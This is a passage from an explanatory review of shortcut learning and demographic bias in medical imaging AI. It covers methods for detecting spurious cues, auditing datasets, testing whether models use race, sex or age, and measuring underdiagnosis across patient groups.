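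Editing or masking a cue gives more direct evidence, because the tester knows what changed. But an edit can affect a model's output just by making the image look strange, so controls like the random patches are important. Removing one cue may also leave many others, as blacking out the metal marker would have done. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Editing and masking also work only for cues that somebody has thought of.

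DeGrave and colleagues widened the search with software that redraws a negative X-ray to resemble a positive one, and vice versa. The software changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it often changed the markers and the edges of the image too. The diagnostic networks usually reversed their answers on the redrawn images, which confirms that the software had altered the features they relied on. This can't show how much each feature mattered, because the lungs and the markers changed together.

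Heat maps colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model, and they are popular because they are quick to make. In the COVID-19 study they often highlighted markers, image corners and the diaphragm, and in the melanoma study they highlighted the ink. They locate the evidence a model used but don't identify it, so a bright patch over the lungs could reflect pneumonia or a scanner's contrast settings. Achara and colleagues object that people usually inspect these maps one image at a time and assume that any shortcut will be visible to a human. Heat maps are probably best for suggesting cues to test by editing the image.

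Testers who have no records of drains, wards or scanners can look for clusters of errors. They collect the images the model got wrong, use software to group similar ones, and ask a radiologist what each group has in common. Collapsed lungs without drains might well form one group. But the software may group images by obvious similarities unrelated to the errors, and a radiologist can find a pattern in a group that arose by chance. A cluster is more convincing if the model also fails on new images of the same type.

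The method is weakest when the shortcut works throughout the benchmark, as it nearly did for COVID-19, because the model then makes few errors to group. Achara and colleagues describe an earlier technique that avoids this problem by clustering the heat maps themselves, including those for correct answers. This technique can reveal strategies a model uses repeatedly, but they note that it lacks a statistical test of whether a pattern holds across the dataset.

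### Auditing a dataset before training

A developer can also look for likely shortcuts before building a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, an audit developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. G-AUDIT calculates two numbers for each recorded attribute of an image, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph.

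The first is utility, meaning how much the attribute reveals about the label. If Y is the label and A the attribute,

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the two-hospital example these are the two average penalties, 0.464 and 0.349, so knowing the hospital removes 0.115. Drenkow and colleagues adjust the figure for chance and rescale it, so that 1 means the attribute gives the label away completely.

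The second number is detectability, which is how well a network can predict the attribute from the image alone. The researchers train a network on part of the dataset, use it to predict the attribute for the rest, and rotate the parts until every image has a prediction. They then measure how much information the predictions give about the true attribute. But if melanoma is more common in older people, a network could partly predict someone's age by recognising melanoma. When the disease affects how the image looks, they therefore train separate networks on images with and without the disease.

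An attribute is a likely shortcut if it scores high on both. The researchers ran the audit on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images. They reduced the labels to malignant or benign and left out images with missing records.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
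| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour (Fitzpatrick scale) | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year, height and width ranked highest. They have no medical connection with cancer, but they can indicate which camera or clinic produced an image. The researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions, so the network must have detected traces of the original format or of something linked to it. Resizing left similar traces in the web photographs that Saleknia and Sabokrou studied.

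The utilities are small, which makes it hard to judge how much harm they could do. Drenkow and colleagues therefore added a watermark to the images and varied how closely it matched the label. They trained a model on each version, then tested it on images where the watermark always indicated the wrong label. When the watermark's utility matched those measured for the real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. They treat this as an approximate worst case. The watermark was perfectly visible and the test completely reversed its relationship to the label, which is unlikely with a real camera or clinic.

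The zero for skin colour means that skin colour didn't help to predict malignancy in this dataset. A dataset with very few dark-skinned patients could produce the same zero, and a model trained on it could still miss many of their cancers.

The audit also depends on which attributes the dataset records. The researchers suggest it would have found the chest-drain problem automatically, but it could do so only if the dataset recorded which X-rays contained a drain. An expert still has to interpret the results, since an attribute like age may be a real risk factor. There is some evidence that the approach works when the records exist. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version for medical images, reports that this version reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts in tests with hundreds of trained models.

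A developer can check some image properties for shortcuts without records. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, the property is a possible shortcut. The researchers found both cues in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections may still contain other shortcuts, because the method tests only the properties its networks can detect.

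### Locating the cue and separating it from the disease

Achara and colleagues designed OSCAR to make heat maps more rigorous. It compares three models: the diagnostic model being tested, a second diagnostic model trained on data balanced for some attribute, and a third trained to predict that attribute. In their chest X-ray experiment, the disease was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was the patient's sex.

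The method uses each model to make a heat map for every test image, divides the maps into regions, and ranks the regions by average influence. It then combines the rankings across the test set. If the diagnostic model's rankings are closer to the attribute model's than the balanced model's are, the diagnostic model is probably using the attribute. Because the comparison covers the whole test set, it can produce a statistical test as well as a map of the suspect regions, even when a person would see nothing unusual in them.

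The researchers also tried OSCAR on celebrity photographs and on brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. They report that the results were stable across repeated training runs and that the measures varied with how strongly the attribute was linked to the label. Reducing the influence of the suspect regions narrowed the gap for the worst-off group. However, someone must supply the attribute labels and enough data to train a balanced model, so OSCAR can test a suspicion about sex or scanner type but won't discover an unrecorded cue. The evidence is also correlational, and two models can rely on the same region for different reasons.

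Once a developer knows the cue, they can try to train a model that keeps it apart from the disease. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways of doing this. Most of them split the model's internal description of an image into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the cue, and minimise

classification error + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

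Here D measures how closely the parts are related, and λ sets its weight. Another method trains one part of the network to predict the cue while the rest learns to prevent this. The simplest method in the comparison was rebalancing, which repeats images from the rarer combinations of disease and cue until the two are less closely linked.

The tests used handwritten digits, chest X-rays and scans of the retina. When the cue and the label were strongly linked in training, the methods improved classification. Combining rebalancing with separation worked best and was more robust than rebalancing alone. Models with similar scores could differ in how well they had separated the cue, so an improved score doesn't prove that the separation worked.

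One of their measures, maximum mean discrepancy, seems poorly suited to testing whether z₁ and z₂ are independent. It checks only whether they have the same distribution, so two identical copies would pass. All of the separation methods also need a label for the cue on the training images. Whether such corrections hold up in a new hospital is a separate question.

### When the cue depends on who the patient is

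A shortcut becomes unfair when the cue is more common in some groups than in others. With a threshold between 1% and 34%, the two-hospital model flags everyone at A and nobody at B. It catches 340 of the 350 pneumonia cases, so its overall miss rate is 3%, but it misses every case at B. If one ethnic group mostly uses hospital B, that group suffers most of the missed cases, even though the model never used ethnicity.

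The same thing can happen inside a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department, and the images revealed which was which. Suppose a model has learned to be more suspicious of ward images, and misses 10% of pneumonia cases on the wards and 30% in the emergency department. If 80% of group A's cases and 40% of group B's are on the wards, the miss rates are

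group A: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

group B: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%

The model treats both groups identically within each department, yet the overall fairness gap is 8 percentage points. Comparing the groups within each department would help a tester find the cause, but the gap would still be unacceptable because patients in group B would go home with undiagnosed pneumonia more often.

Drenkow and colleagues audited datasets of medical notes used to detect stigmatising language about patients. In two of three tasks, the clinical specialty gave more information about the label than race or sex did. But the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were all female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that relied on specialty could therefore perform differently by sex and race, and an audit that checked only sex and race might miss the reason.

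Equipment can have the same effect. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes skin images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic's images often included a ruler for tracking a tumour's growth. Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers behind G-AUDIT, asks what happens when someone uses a model trained on these images with a smartphone and no ruler. "You have just created health disparity," he says. People who can't easily see a specialist would be more likely to depend on the phone, and the model could score their tumour lower than it would score the same tumour at the cancer clinic.

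Treatment may be the most worrying cue, because the patients who lack it can be those the health system has already served badly. If one group waits longer for chest drains, more of its X-rays of collapsed lungs will show no drain. A model that relies on drains would then miss that group's cases more often, which could delay their treatment further.

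## Testing whether a model uses race, sex or age to predict disease

A model can treat groups differently because their images show different equipment or treatment. It could also detect a patient's race, sex or age from the image and use that to predict disease. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks can identify a patient's race from an X-ray. Many radiologists had assumed that a model couldn't use race to predict disease, because they can't identify a patient's race from an X-ray themselves.

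Researchers trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using nine datasets of X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. On three large chest X-ray collections, the AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 for new patients from the same collection and 0.91 to 0.98 for patients from the other two. The AUC for distinguishing Black patients from White patients was 0.96 on chest CT scans (0.87 and 0.90 on CT scans from elsewhere), about 0.91 on neck X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms.

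The obvious explanations accounted for little of the networks' ability to predict race. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and recorded diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and build together gave 0.65. The networks also did well on X-rays with no sign of disease, and on those in which the researchers had dimmed the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density. But when the researchers trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75. The main text gives no reason for the drop. The training set may have been smaller, or disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest.

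Networks could also identify race from degraded X-rays. At 160 by 160 pixels the AUC was above 0.95, and at 4 by 4 it was still better than chance. Adding noise to the test images lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring them lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. When the researchers filtered out the broad shapes and kept only fine texture, radiologists couldn't recognise the results as X-rays, but networks trained on them still identified race well.

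In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the paper, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided each X-ray into nine squares. Blacking out any one square left the AUC for predicting race at 0.90 or 0.91. Training on a single square gave an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88 for squares in the top row and 0.60 for the bottom middle square. A developer therefore can't hide a patient's race just by cropping or blurring the image.

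### What the networks detect

Gichoya and colleagues couldn't identify the features responsible. They treat race as a social category, so there is no reason to expect it to have a single anatomical sign. Performance held up when they used images from a single hospital location or type of equipment, which counts against the simplest explanation, which is that different groups go to different hospitals.

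*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links part of the signal to how the X-ray is taken, and reports that reducing this influence also reduced underdiagnosis bias. *RadDiff* (2026) presents software that describes in words how two sets of scans differ. Its developers compared X-rays that a network had confidently classified as White or Asian, and concluded that the network relied mostly on non-biological cues. But such software can report only differences that people can put into words, so it could miss a signal like the one in the filtered images, which carried information about race that nobody could see.

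Much of the information that models use to predict race from heart scans lies outside the heart. Lee (2025), in *AI can guess racial categories from heart scans*, reports that models told Black from White patients with up to 96% accuracy. The underlying study, *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, found that the networks responded most to fat under the skin and to image artefacts. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images, and fell when they cropped tightly around it.

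Ultrasound of the heart gave a much weaker result. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained a network on videos from 99,909 patients at Stanford. At a Los Angeles hospital, its AUC was 0.85 for sex but only 0.63 to 0.71 for race. They then varied how strongly race was linked to sex in the training data. As the link approached 100%, the AUC for race rose to about 0.85, because the network could predict race by recognising sex. They argue that differences in age, sex and illness could explain most of the weak signal for race. This is convincing for ultrasound, but for chest X-rays, predicting race from the same kinds of differences gave an AUC of only 0.65, while the networks exceeded 0.95.

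A doctor who checks a model's answers is unlikely to notice if the model relies on race. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, three experienced radiologists tried to judge sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays, and a simple classifier attached to a model did better.

### Why detecting race doesn't prove use

A model encodes an attribute if someone can recover it from the model's internal description of an image. It uses the attribute if that information changes its predictions.

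The usual test for encoding is a probe. A tester takes a network trained to detect disease, removes its final decision layer and freezes the rest. They then train a new final layer to predict race from the frozen network's output. Banerjee and colleagues got AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86 this way, and concluded that disease models were likely to use race in their decisions.

A simple example shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose a network describes each image with two numbers, z₁ and z₂, which are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount. The disease score is z₁ + z₂, and the patient's group depends on whether z₁ − z₂ is positive. A probe can identify the group perfectly. But

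Cov(z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂) = Var(z₁) − Var(z₂) = 0

so the disease score has no correlation with the quantity that determines the group. The probe succeeds because it learns its own way of combining the numbers, which the disease model never uses.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) used CheXpert X-rays to demonstrate the problem. They attached the same kind of probe to four networks, including one trained only on everyday photographs and an untrained one with random settings. The table shows the probe's AUC for identifying each group.

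| What the frozen network had learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random settings) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe predicted race as well from the network trained on photographs as from the disease model, although the photograph network can't have learned to use race in diagnosing disease. A high probe score therefore shows only that a model could use race in its diagnoses.

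### Matching the groups and inspecting the features

Glocker and colleagues then looked for better evidence that a model uses race, sex or age to predict disease. They began with error rates, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* had used to show that chest X-ray models wrongly clear some groups more often than others. At a threshold where the model wrongly cleared 20% of all CheXpert patients with a finding, it wrongly cleared 23% of Black patients with a finding.

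But Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average, and their rates of disease differed. The researchers redrew the test set, picking some patients more than once and others not at all, so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same disease rates. The figure for Black patients fell to 20%. On MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, it fell from 25% to 21%.

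This suggests that the makeup of the groups caused most of the gap, though the gap would still harm patients at a hospital with the original mix. Resampling can't correct label bias, and it didn't remove every difference. The CheXpert model still found 72% of cases of fluid around the lungs in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

To see whether the model might be using race, the researchers examined the 1,024 numbers it used to describe each X-ray. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these numbers vary most. The main direction separated ill patients from healthy ones. Younger patients clustered with the healthy, but race and sex showed no obvious pattern. When the researchers trained another model to predict disease, sex and race together, it encoded the three largely in separate directions, and its disease predictions were about as accurate as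 the first model's.

The researchers found no strong evidence that the model used race, but they warn that visual inspection can miss weak links. Scores for fluid around the lungs did differ between Black and White patients in statistical tests. The results may also vary between models. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* applied the same inspection to a foundation model, a large network that developers adapt to many tasks, and found larger differences by sex and race than in a model trained on CheXpert.

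### Changing how strongly a model encodes age

A more direct approach is to change how much a model encodes an attribute and see whether its fairness changes. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, call their version ShorT. They give a network two final layers, one for disease and one for age, and adjust the layers they share according to

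gradient of disease error + λ × gradient of age error

A positive λ makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, and a negative λ makes them encode it less strongly. The researchers trained 125 models with 25 values of λ. They measured encoding with a probe that predicted each patient's age, and measured fairness by how much the true positive and false positive rates changed with age. If a model uses age as a shortcut, stronger encoding should make it less fair.

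The researchers tried this on NIH chest X-rays, using models trained to detect fluid around the lungs. Patients with the condition were on average about three years older than those without. The rank correlation between the probe's error and unfairness was −0.22, which indicates a weak shortcut. A larger error means the model encodes age more weakly, so a negative correlation means that stronger encoding goes with more unfairness. When the researchers removed patients to widen the age difference to 11 years, the correlation was −0.67. When they balanced the ages, it was no longer statistically significant.

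Among models whose probes predicted age with similar errors, between 8.5 and 9.5 years, performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and 47% after training on biased data. So models that encode age about equally well can differ greatly in fairness. This is a reason for caution about *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, which connects encoding with fairness gaps.

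ShorT also found a shortcut based on race in a model that detects enlarged hearts. Some versions that encoded race less strongly were fairer and just as accurate. A skin model was much worse at detecting acne in older patients, but changing how strongly it encoded age had no clear effect. Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning probably isn't the main cause of this gap. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because the correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.07), close to the −0.22 they counted as a shortcut in the X-rays.

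The method needs enough patients in each group to measure fairness reliably, and varying λ must change how strongly the model encodes race, sex or age over a wide range. It can detect a shortcut but doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut causes. It also requires training many new models, which a hospital buying a finished product usually can't do.

### Erasing an attribute

Another approach is to remove an attribute from a model's description of each image, retrain a simple disease classifier on what remains, and measure how much accuracy the classifier loses. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with six models, ten X-ray findings and 24 patient attributes, using 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR.

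| Attribute | Probe's AUC for the attribute | Average AUC lost after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Removing heart failure caused the largest loss in performance, even though it was the hardest of the three to detect. The strength of the link between an attribute and a finding in the patient records predicted the loss much better than how strongly the models encoded the attribute.

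Disease detection still differed between racial groups. The gap in AUC between the best and worst of four groups averaged about 0.07, and removing information about race barely changed it. Some of that gap is probably due to imprecise estimates for small groups. The method removes only information that a linear classifier could use, and a small neural network could still identify race afterwards with an AUC of 0.91. The results therefore show that the model made little linear use of race, but a more complex classifier might use the information that remains.

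Even a clear loss of accuracy has two possible explanations. Glaucoma is more common in older people, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. If removing information about age makes a model worse at detecting glaucoma, the model may have been treating old-looking eyes as diseased, or the removal may have also taken out signs of glaucoma. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, calls the first case a shortcut and the second an overlap, and offers a test to distinguish them.

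The test pairs each ill patient with a healthy one of the same sex whose age differs by no more than two years. Age and sex are then almost useless for predicting who is ill, so if the classifier was using them as a shortcut, removing them should no longer reduce its performance. If removing them also erases signs of the disease, performance should still drop.

Removing any information can cost a little accuracy. As a control, Sharma shuffles ages and sexes between patients and removes those false attributes instead. The excess loss is

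loss from removing real age and sex − average loss from removing shuffled age and sex

Sharma repeated this with 20 different sets of pairs. The audit covered six foundation models on two collections of retinal photographs, ODIR-5K and PAPILA, and on chest X-rays from NIH. The table gives the range across the three models tested on each task.

| Task | AUC lost, all patients | Excess loss, matched on age | Excess loss, matched on age and sex |
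|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 0.008 to 0.022 | up to 0.008 | under 0.001 |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 0.032 to 0.090 | none | not tested |
| Enlarged heart, NIH | up to 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.008 | under 0.001 |
| Fluid around the lungs, NIH | 0.013 to 0.022 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain every drop in performance. Matching on age alone would have been misleading for ODIR-5K and enlarged hearts, because part of the drop came from sex. The models had also learned something about disease, since classifiers still detected glaucoma in age-matched eyes from PAPILA with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.80.

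The audit included checks with known answers. When Sharma made the healthy group in ODIR-5K younger, the ordinary loss for one model rose from 0.030 to 0.058, but the excess loss after age matching hardly changed. When he altered a chest X-ray model's descriptions of ill patients to resemble those of older patients, the test detected an excess loss of 0.010 or 0.024, depending on the size of the change. But the test also gave false alarms of up to 0.005 in one model, so it can't rule out a smaller overlap. PAPILA provided only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well.

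Adapting a model to a small dataset can strengthen a shortcut without changing the model's AUC. When Sharma trained a retinal model further on PAPILA, its AUC stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between age and glaucoma score among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. A buyer needs only the scores, ages and diagnoses to check whether scores rise with age in healthy people, but this check doesn't explain why they do.

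### When a model should use age or sex

The matching in Sharma's test removes the link between age and disease whether that link is a quirk of the dataset or a medical fact. PAPILA exaggerates the link because its healthy volunteers are younger than its patients, but glaucoma is also more common in older people. Some of what counts as a shortcut under this test could therefore be useful in a clinic.

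Suppose 2% of 45-year-olds and 10% of 75-year-olds have glaucoma, and a sign in an eye scan is ten times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. The sign multiplies the odds of glaucoma by ten, so the probability of disease is 17% for a 45-year-old with the sign and 53% for a 75-year-old with it. A model that ignored age would be less accurate for both. But if 40% of the 75-year-olds in the training data had glaucoma, a model could learn to overestimate the effect of age and give the older patient a probability of 87%.

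In *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) also argue that a model may need demographic information when disease rates differ between groups. They cite Weng and colleagues' warning that removing this information from a general-purpose model could make later models built on it worse, particularly for historically marginalised patients.

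The case for using an attribute is strongest when a difference in disease rates has a medical explanation and also holds at the clinic using the model. A tester can compare disease rates by age and sex in the training data with local records. They can also check whether the model's scores match the disease rates within each group. If a model gives a set of 75-year-olds a 50% chance of glaucoma, about half of them should have it, and the same should be true of 45-year-olds given that score. This second check can't reveal label bias, because it relies on the recorded diagnoses.

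The case for using race to predict disease is usually weaker. Brown and colleagues treat race as a social construct and consider any use of it likely to be a shortcut. Recorded differences between racial groups can come from unequal access to care, as in the dermatology example, and may not hold at another hospital.

Even when using race, sex or age is medically justified, it can harm patients from groups that get the disease less often. With a threshold of 50%, the model in the glaucoma example would flag the 75-year-old and miss the 45-year-old with the same sign. A model could miss breast cancer in men and melanoma in dark-skinned people for the same reason. A clinic could lower the threshold for younger patients, but this would cause more false alarms among them.

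The right choice also depends on how the score is used. If a score of 53% already accounts for age, a doctor who raises it because the patient is 75 counts age twice. A score based only on signs of disease may be safer when doctors will consider age themselves. But leaving out age could make decisions worse if the program alone decides who gets a referral.

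## Measuring missed cases in each group of patients and pedestrians

A tester can measure how many ill patients a model misses in each group without knowing which cues the model uses. Whether a missed patient counts as a false negative or a false positive depends on the label being tested. For the label "pneumonia", a missed pneumonia patient is a false negative. Many chest X-ray models also have a "no finding" label, which means that the model detected no disease. An ill patient who is given this label counts as a false positive for it.

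The false positive rate for "no finding" is therefore the underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients whom the model calls healthy:

underdiagnosis rate in a group = P(model reports "no finding" | patient is in the group and is ill)

When a hospital uses a model for triage, to decide whom a doctor should see first, the error to measure is usually the missed case, in which the model calls a sick patient healthy. That patient may wait much longer or go home untreated, whereas a patient given the wrong diagnosis still sees a doctor, who may correct the mistake.

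A doctor with a "no finding" report might instead want to know how likely the patient is to be ill anyway. The two measures can favour different groups, as in this invented example with 1,000 patients in each age group.

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 700 |
| Ill but called healthy | 60 (30% of the ill) | 105 (15% of the ill) |
| Healthy and called healthy | 720 | 240 |
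| Share of "no finding" reports that are wrong | 8% | 30% |

The model is twice as likely to miss an ill younger patient as an ill older one, but its "no finding" reports are far more reliable for younger patients because fewer of them are ill. When disease rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can equalise the miss rate, the false alarm rate and the reliability of its reports at the same time, so someone has to choose which matters most for the job.

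### How one threshold gives groups different miss rates

Equal AUCs don't guarantee equal miss rates. Suppose that the disease scores of healthy people in group A follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of ill people follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. In group B, both curves sit half a point lower. The AUC depends only on the distance between the curves, so it is 0.92 in both groups. If the threshold is 1 and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, the miss rates are

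group A: Φ(1 − 2) = 16%

group B: Φ(1 − 1.5) = 31%

The model also wrongly flags 16% of healthy people in group A and only 7% in group B. It ranks patients equally well within each group, but the shared threshold is too high for group B. A group's scores might be lower because the disease was rarer in that group in the training data, or because the group's usual scanner produces fainter images.

### Underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

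The best-known study of this error is *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. They trained networks on 371,858 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, 223,648 from CheXpert and 112,120 from NIH, and on the three collections combined. For each, they chose a single threshold for all patients. Only MIMIC-CXR included race and type of insurance. They used Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, as a rough sign of poverty.

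In MIMIC-CXR, the networks wrongly labeled ill patients as healthy more often when the patients were female, under 20, Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid. The error rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. It was higher for Hispanic women than for White women, and highest for under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. But the smallest combined groups did not consistently have the highest rates, so scarcity in the training data probably doesn't fully explain the differences.

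Women and younger patients also had the highest rates of missed cases in CheXpert and in the combined data, while men and people over 80 had the highest rates in the NIH data. The NIH hospital admits only patients with an illness that its researchers are studying, and its X-rays had a different set of disease labels, so "no finding" meant something different there.

Groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, since a network that was simply worse at reading a group's X-rays should make more errors of both kinds. The pattern is evidence against random error, but a shift in scores alone produces the same pattern in the bell curves above.

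The type of disease could also explain part of the gap. Missed patients were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have fluid around the lungs. A group with more lesions would therefore have a higher miss rate even if the network detected each disease equally well in every group.

### The dispute over labels and disease rates

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the experiment couldn't distinguish a biased network from biased data. The groups differed in age and in how often they were ill. Among women over 40 in CheXpert, 7% of White patients and 9% of Asian and Black patients had the label "no finding". Among women under 40, the figures were 15% for White patients, 14% for Asian patients and 21% for Black patients. They would expect a single threshold to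 produce different error rates in groups that differ like this. In a later resampling experiment by Glocker and colleagues, most of the excess in missed cases among Black patients disappeared once the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates, which supports the objection.

They also object to the labels, which came from software that reads radiologists' reports. When radiologists checked a sample from CheXpert, the software's F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76. Radiologists may also have missed some diagnoses when they wrote the reports. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random, so any systematic errors in the training labels were in the test labels too.

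Suppose that 100 people in a group are ill, but their doctors recorded 30 of them as healthy. A network that reproduces the doctors' labels has a measured underdiagnosis rate of zero, although it misses 30% of the people who are ill. A network that correctly identifies all 100 scores worse, because the 30 people the doctors missed are counted as false alarms.

This problem can't explain the published gaps, though. It would add false alarms in the groups that doctors underdiagnose, but the study found fewer false alarms in the groups with more missed disease. If doctors did underdiagnose those groups, the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

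Label errors in the other direction could exaggerate the gap. Suppose the software wrongly records a finding for a quarter of healthy people, and that 21% of Black women under 40 and 7% of White women over 40 are healthy. About 6% of the recorded findings in the first group would then be false, compared with 2% in the second, so even a perfect network would appear to miss those percentages of cases.

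*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) was a second critique, and the original researchers answered both critiques in *Nature Medicine*. The original paper had already acknowledged that the labels might contain doctors' biases. It had also argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when disease rates differ, because a group is still at a disadvantage if the model misses a larger share of its ill members.

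An ill patient who is sent home because the model missed the disease suffers the same harm whatever caused the error, but the right fix depends on the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues say that developers can correct for differences in age and disease rates by resampling, reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds. If the labels are wrong for one group, relabeling the images is the most effective remedy and perhaps the only one.

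Adjusting thresholds also has drawbacks. A separate threshold for group B in the bell-curve example would remove the gap, but only because the two groups had the same AUC. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that when the AUCs differ, making both error rates equal can require worsening the model's answers for one group. A hospital would also have to know each patient's group, and it would have few cases from which to set the threshold for a group such as young Hispanic women on Medicaid.

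The study is good evidence that networks disagreed with the recorded diagnoses unevenly across groups, but weaker evidence of how many ill patients in each group the networks would miss.

### How many ill patients a group needs

Two misses among 20 ill patients is a miss rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 30%. A standard formula for this interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

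[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of ill patients and z is 1.96. With 20 misses among 200 patients, the interval narrows to between 7% and 15%.

A model can miss no cases in a small group and still have a high true miss rate. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of seeing no misses in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when r is about 3/n, so a model that misses none of 30 ill patients could still have a true miss rate of 10%. To rule out a rate above 1% at 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300 ill patients with no misses.

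Even a large test set can contain few ill patients from a particular group. If 3% of 10,000 X-rays come from one group and a tenth of those show the disease, the tester has 30 cases from that group. If the miss rate is 10% in one group and 20% in another, a tester needs about 200 ill patients from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Published intervals don't always include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained each network five times, tested all five versions on the same patients, and based their intervals on the differences between the results. Those intervals mostly reflect how much the result varies between training runs, not how much it would vary with other patients. The underdiagnosis rate for people over 80 in the NIH data was calculated from only 37 images. If a network had got 11 of those wrong, the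 rate would be 30%, with an interval of roughly 17% to 46%.

Some measures also make a model's performance on small groups look worse than it is. Ferrante and Echeveste cite expected calibration error, a common measure of how far a model's scores are from the actual disease rates. This error rises as the number of test cases falls, so the scores can appear less reliable for a small group even when they aren't.

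They also warn that a good result in a group with poor access to care can be misleading, because its members may reach the hospital later, with more advanced disease that is easier to see. Suppose group B has poorer access to care than group A, and a model finds 95% of advanced cases in both groups, but 70% of early cases in group A and 60% in group B. If half of group A's cases and a fifth of group B's are early, the model finds 82.5% of all cases in group A and 88% in group B. Its overall result is better for group B, although it is worse at finding that group's early cases. Testers can avoid this mistake by comparing cases at the same stage, but this divides the groups further and makes the sample size problem worse.

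### Chest X-ray models compared with radiologists

A model's fairness gap is easier to judge when compared with the gap for the doctors who would otherwise read the images. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, first posted in 2024 and published in 2025, makes this comparison for CheXzero, a model trained on MIMIC-CXR X-rays and their written reports, without disease labels. To test for pneumonia, the researchers have the model compare an X-ray with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" and see which matches more closely.

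On 666 X-rays from CheXpert, CheXzero detected three findings at least as well as three board-certified radiologists, with AUCs between 0.917 and 0.938. But its miss rates differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' average miss rates did. The gap was especially large between White men and Black women.

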